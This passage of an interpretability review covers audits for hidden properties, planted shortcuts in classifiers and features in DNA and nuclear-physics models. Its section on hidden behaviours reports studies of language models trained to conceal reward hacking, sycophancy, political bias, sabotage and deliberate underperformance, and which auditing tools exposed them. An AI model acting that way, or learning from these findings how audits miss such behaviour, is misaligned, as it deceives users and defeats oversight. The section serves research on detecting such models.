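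The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours, including failed runs, for models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues used about 800 GPU-hours for models of up to 160 million parameters, even though they altered only a short period of training. Dai and colleagues' design requires about 250 retrained models, which was feasible because each had only about 67 million parameters.

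Influence scores take much less compute than retraining. Chen and colleagues used 384 GPU-hours to trace an induction head in a model with 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain the model to check the result. A reasonable compromise is to use the scores to choose which documents to remove, and run retraining experiments only for those documents. Starting from a partly trained network saves more compute, but if the feature has already begun to form, the experiment can only show which documents strengthen or maintain it.

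## Searches for properties that nobody had pointed out

Researchers have mostly tested features for properties they already knew about, such as DNA, plural nouns or the state of an Othello board. An autoencoder trains without labels, so it might reveal properties that nobody thought to look for. Someone would still have to notice such a property in a long list of active latents and then show that the network learned it.

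Some researchers measure how well such a search works by training a network to have a particular property and asking people or models who don't know the property to find it. The researchers already know that training produced the property and which data they used, so they only need to learn whether the searchers find it and what evidence leads them to it.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

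In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a reward-hacking objective, meaning that it sought high scores in ways its trainers did not intend, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams who did not know the objective found it. People can't repeat such a search once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues measured how much each search tool helps by using an AI agent that starts afresh each time.

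Researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from synthetic documents that described it. All had further training not to reveal the behaviour when asked. An agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Using ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs.

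One of the extra tools used a sparse autoencoder. It ran 50 general prompts through the model and listed the labels of the 50 most active latents on each token, leaving out tokens whose labels had no common theme. It helped little with any type of model. The most successful tools did not use activations. In the best one, a second model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This tool raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent.

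The autoencoder did help with one model, which had learned from synthetic documents to be sceptical of AI regulation.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Varied forced beginnings to the model's answers | 15 |
| Varied openings continued as plain text | 15 |

An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The agent saw autoencoder latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so it asked about AI policy until the model's answers showed the bias. If the autoencoder made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur in about one comparison in 130. With 56 models to choose from, one such gap would not be very surprising, but here the agent's questions clearly followed from the latents.

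The company Goodfire had fitted the autoencoder to the original Llama model, so these latents existed before the planted training and are not evidence that it created a feature. At most, the training made them more active on general prompts, which a researcher could check by running the same prompts through the original model. The agent formed a hypothesis from the latents and confirmed it with the model's answers.

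A list of latents can also contain a good clue that the searcher doesn't follow up. Another model had learned to hard-code the answers to programming tests, and its list included a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of looking for hard-coded answers. A more capable agent might have made the connection. But on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and were then trained not to reveal the behaviour, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

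A hidden property is easier to find when the searcher knows what kind of property it is. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes models trained to give hints about a secret word without using it. In the model whose word was "smile", the latent for that word was strongly active on several tokens of a response that never contained it. This is good evidence that the activations represented the word. However, the researchers knew that the secret was a single word, and they could often find it without an autoencoder. They used the model's output weights to turn a middle layer's activations into token probabilities, and ignored words the model had already used. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), where one secret is the user's gender, the auditor also receives some information about the secret in advance. Neither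 test measures how well a latent would reveal a secret of an unknown kind.

Some audits succeed without any features. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who did not know which models were which, identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries exposed only one saboteur, because clear evidence from single conversations got lost among thousands of others. The saboteurs had not been trained to avoid detection, so this was a fairly easy test. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a harder one by Taylor and colleagues, in which outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

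*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes exposing hidden behaviours in another way, by fine-tuning a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers. In controlled settings, this brought out hidden behaviours even without the context that triggers them and with fine-tuning data that did not closely match them. The paper leaves a comparison with other auditing methods to later work.

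### Planted shortcuts in image classifiers

Researchers ran similar tests on image classifiers before sparse autoencoders became common. A classifier may learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three shortcuts: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to hand X-rays of prepubertal children and trained networks to estimate bone age.

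To confirm that a network used a shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the shortcut if it then put more than 85 per cent of these images in the class associated with it. In the normal networks used for comparison, the figure was below 10 per cent for every shortcut.

They then tested three kinds of explanation. Attribution methods highlight the pixels that most affected the answer. Concept activation measures how much the answer depends on a direction for a concept the user chose. Influence functions rank the training images. When the user already suspected the tag or the stripes, attributions and concept activation could confirm the suspicion, but both methods were much less reliable for the blur. The attribution methods also tended to highlight the tag in networks that did not rely on it.

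Concept activation failed when the user did not suspect the shortcut. Like probes, it can test only concepts that someone has named, and a network that relied on the tag had much the same scores on the medical concepts as a normal network.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median answers for classifiers that relied on a shortcut.

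| Explanation shown | People who did not know about possible shortcuts | People who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted pixels | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

Only people who knew about possible shortcuts and saw concept activations rejected the classifiers. The other explanations may have made people a little more cautious, since the median fell from 4 to 3. But people who saw ranked training images also gave normal classifiers a median of 3, so their caution did not depend on the shortcut.

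*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, and argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts after all. Adebayo and colleagues' own figures are consistent with this. On X-rays without the tag, three of the four attribution methods gave noticeably different results for the two kinds of network, with similarity scores of only 0.35 to 0.39. But an engineer with just one network has no copy without the shortcut to compare it with, and would have to recognise the problem from the highlighted pixels alone.

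### A stock phrase in Tulu-3

A search can also start from the training data instead of the network. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open language model based on Llama 3.1 8B. They passed 10,000 prompt-response pairs from this data through a model other than Tulu-3, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which latents in its sparse autoencoder were active on each text. The latents served as about 61,500 ready-made labels for the text, such as mathematics or expressions of hope.

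They then looked for pairs of latents that occur together unusually often, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log(pᵢⱼ / (pᵢpⱼ)) / (−log pᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of examples in which each latent is active, and pᵢⱼ is the share in which both are. The score is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if neither is active without the other. Suppose 10 per cent of prompts involve mathematics, 4 per cent of responses express hope, and 3 per cent of examples have both. The two then occur together 7.5 times as often as they would by chance, and the score is about 0.57. Many high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so Jiang and colleagues kept only pairs whose labels have dissimilar meanings.

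Researchers tested the method by mixing a few texts with artificial correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, into a sample of The Pile. The latents revealed the correlations. A language model given the same texts found the correlations only inconsistently, depending on the order of the texts.

The researchers applied the method to Tulu-3's data and found that mathematics, lists and LaTeX in prompts tended to occur with expressions of hope in responses. When they read the examples, they saw that responses to mathematics problems often included "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the data. The language model they used for comparison did not find this link.

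This link was found in the data, and Tulu-3 might not have learned it. Jiang and colleagues therefore wrote new prompts that varied in five traits and had Tulu-3 answer them. The model often produced the phrase when a problem had several parts and mentioned a character, and sometimes did so even for coding problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same base model, never produced it.

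Tulu-3's behaviour alone shows that it learned the link, and the comparison with Meta's version makes Tulu-3's fine-tuning data by far the most likely source. Confirming the source directly would require removing the phrase from the data and retraining. These results do not show how Tulu-3 represents the link, or whether it has a single feature for it. Counting common phrases in the responses would probably also have found "I hope it is correct", but would not have suggested which traits of a prompt trigger it.

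Jiang and colleagues used the same approach to compare the outputs of successive OpenAI models. The latents suggested that newer models personify objects more often in role-play. To test this, the researchers generated 185 role-play prompts and had a language model judge the answers, which confirmed the trend.

### Fragment length in a model of blood DNA

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes a possible new sign of Alzheimer's disease that Goodfire found by studying a network called Pleiades. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, which has 7 billion parameters, on human DNA. Its tokens represent nucleotides and methyl groups, which are chemical marks on DNA that affect gene activity. Prima Mente had also trained a separate classifier to detect Alzheimer's from Pleiades's activations on loose fragments of DNA found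 in blood. The classifier's training data came from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had the disease.

Goodfire fitted a sparse autoencoder to Pleiades's last layer and used gradients to estimate how much each latent contributed to the classifier's answers. Nine latents accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked methylation, but not fragment length, to Alzheimer's.

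To test the idea without the network, Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, for 2,478 candidates in total. It kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamples of the training group and combined them in a logistic regression. In the same way, it built classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came from. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for 25 people from a different study.

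| Information used | Area under the curve | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The classifier based on fragment length did better than guessing, which would give 0.5, but it is less clear that it did better than the one based on methylation. The intervals imply standard errors of about 0.10 for length and 0.13 for methylation. If the two estimates were independent, the gap of 0.23 between them would have a standard error of about 0.16, so chance could easily explain it. The estimates are probably correlated because both classifiers judged the same 25 people, and comparing the classifiers person by person could give a more precise answer.

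Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might also reflect confounders or the way the data were collected, rather than the disease, although patients and controls in the training group were similar in age and sex. The test group differed in age and method of diagnosis, and perhaps in how laboratories collected and sequenced the samples. Success on this group makes a quirk of the first study a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out a confounder that both studies share, such as a medicine that many patients take. The combined classifier scored only 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it does not detect just any brain disease. Goodfire sells this kind of interpretability work, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It describes the study as an early proof of concept, and tests on larger groups are under way.

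The logistic regression used lengths measured directly from the fragments, so the biological result doesn't depend on Pleiades and isn't evidence of what it learned. Probes could read length accurately from the activations in Pleiades's last layer, which shows that those activations contain information about length. The gradients suggest that the classifier uses this information, though removing the nine latents and measuring the loss of accuracy would test this more directly. Even that test would not show that Pleiades itself uses length to predict DNA, because the classifier is a separate network.

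It is unclear whether Pleiades acquired its representation of length through training, because Goodfire reports no comparison with an untrained network. An untrained network might well represent length too. Attention layers with random weights often average fairly evenly over the preceding tokens. If the token vectors were independent and had a mean of zero, the average of n of them would have an expected squared norm proportional to 1/n. This value would be twice as large for a fragment of 100 tokens as for one of 200, a difference that a probe could easily detect. The effect might be weaker for real DNA, which has only four nucleotides and is far from random. But many networks also receive information about each token's position, which would make length even easier to read.

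A better sign of learning would be special treatment of lengths that matter in biology, since an untrained network would have no obvious reason to treat them differently. Activations for fragments of different lengths lie along a U-shaped curve. Goodfire reports unusual curvature at 147 and 167 base pairs, the lengths of DNA in a nucleosome (DNA wrapped around a spool of proteins) without and with the linking piece. But Goodfire describes the curvature at 167 base pairs as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another, so the pattern is unclear. Repeating the measurement on an untrained copy of Pleiades would help to show whether training produced the curve and its unusual curvature at these lengths.

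### Known biology in Evo 2

Features of scientific models more often match things that scientists already know. In February 2025, Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* described latents in Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute. Some were active on the parts of DNA that code for proteins or for certain RNA molecules. Others matched the shapes that parts of a protein fold into, or prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inside a bacterial genome. Goodfire studied layer 26 most closely because it had found the most interesting features there in an initial inspection.

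The researchers confirmed many of these matches by comparing the latents with existing genome annotations. These comparisons show that Evo 2's activations carry information about known biological structures, but they cannot confirm a latent for an unknown structure, because it would match no annotation and might look the same as a meaningless one. Goodfire had only early results from steering, so there was also little evidence that Evo 2 uses these features to predict DNA.

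Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 known prophages. In some genomes it was active at the prophages and almost nowhere else, but in others it was active in many places without prophages. Its average score was 0.636 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation used in the worked example of a feature and its proxy. A classifier trained with labels on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79. "Prophage" is therefore a reasonable description of the feature, though a few well-chosen genomes would make it look more accurate than it is.

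Lindsey and colleagues also measured how much information training adds to the activations of DNA models. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish viral from bacterial DNA, using activations from either trained networks or networks with random weights. The table gives the correlation scores for three of the models.

| Model | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| GENERanno | 0.979 | 0.418 |
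| Nucleotide Transformer v2 | 0.951 | 0.583 |
| megaDNA | 0.910 | 0.260 |

Training made a large difference, but the random networks also performed well above chance, so the prophage feature still needs a comparison with the best-matching latents in randomised versions of Evo 2.

The same study looked for prophages that the annotations had missed. At least two models identified the same 305 regions outside the known prophages. The researchers examined the genes in each region and classified 22 regions as likely viruses and 92 as possible ones. The rest showed weaker signs of a virus or appeared to be something else, often another kind of mobile DNA. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be prophages missing from the annotations. The researchers had to examine the disagreements to find out, as with the DNA that Bricken and colleagues' rule missed. This was much easier than recognising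 a new kind of structure because they already knew what a prophage looks like.

### Known physics in a network trained on atomic nuclei

The best evidence that a network acquired and used a scientific pattern comes from a much smaller model. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks on data about 3,363 atomic nuclei. Each network received the number of protons, Z, and of neutrons, N, and predicted measured quantities such as the binding energy, which is the energy needed to pull the nucleus apart. Physicists have had an approximate formula for this energy since the 1930s:

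E = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃(Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + δ(N, Z)

A is the total number of protons and neutrons, and the coefficients a₁ to a₄ come from measurements. The first term, the volume term, makes the energy grow with the size of the nucleus. The next three reduce it to account for the surface, the repulsion between protons, and any imbalance between the numbers of protons and neutrons. The last term depends on whether N and Z are even or odd, because protons and neutrons tend to form pairs.

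Kitouni and colleagues used principal component analysis, rather than a sparse autoencoder, to find the directions along which activations vary most, and compared these directions with terms from established theory. The component with the most variation in the second-to-last layer closely resembled the volume term. Another resembled the pairing term. A third had a staircase pattern that is missing from the formula but appears in a later theory that explains why nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons are especially stable.

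The match with the volume term is the least surprising, because the network has to predict binding energy, which is roughly proportional to A. The other two matches are more specific, but the researchers chose them from many possible combinations of components and terms, partly by how convincing they looked. The resemblance alone therefore does not show how the network makes its predictions.

The vectors that represent the numbers at the network's input provide better evidence that training produced the structure. Before training, these vectors are unrelated. In trained networks, the vectors for successive numbers formed a helix, with even numbers separate from odd ones. Networks that predicted unseen nuclei more accurately had clearer ordering and a clearer split between even and odd. A helix on its own would have been weak evidence, because principal component analysis can produce wave-like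 shapes from data that contain no waves.

The researchers also altered the helix to see how the predictions changed. Lengthening it shifted the predicted energies by a constant amount, much as changing the volume term would. Widening it made the predicted energy fall more steeply away from the most stable nuclei, much as changing the term for imbalance between protons and neutrons would. They could remove most of the smaller components with little loss of accuracy. The network therefore uses these directions to make its predictions.

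They also found which part of the training data produced each pattern by training networks on one quantity at a time. The helix appeared only in networks trained to predict binding energy. The split between even and odd was clearest in networks trained on separation energies, the energy needed to remove particles from a nucleus. This is more direct evidence of the patterns' source than the other scientific cases provide, though it does not trace the patterns to individual nuclei.

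Kitouni and colleagues describe their result as a "(re)discovery" of known physics. They matched components with terms from existing theories, so this part of the search could not identify a new effect. They also used a program to search for formulas that reproduce the network's activations, and combined these into a new formula for the binding energy. The new formula was more accurate than both the standard formula and the one the program found directly from the data, but it was harder to interpret. The activations may therefore contain something useful that the standard formula lacks, but nobody has yet identified it as a physical effect.
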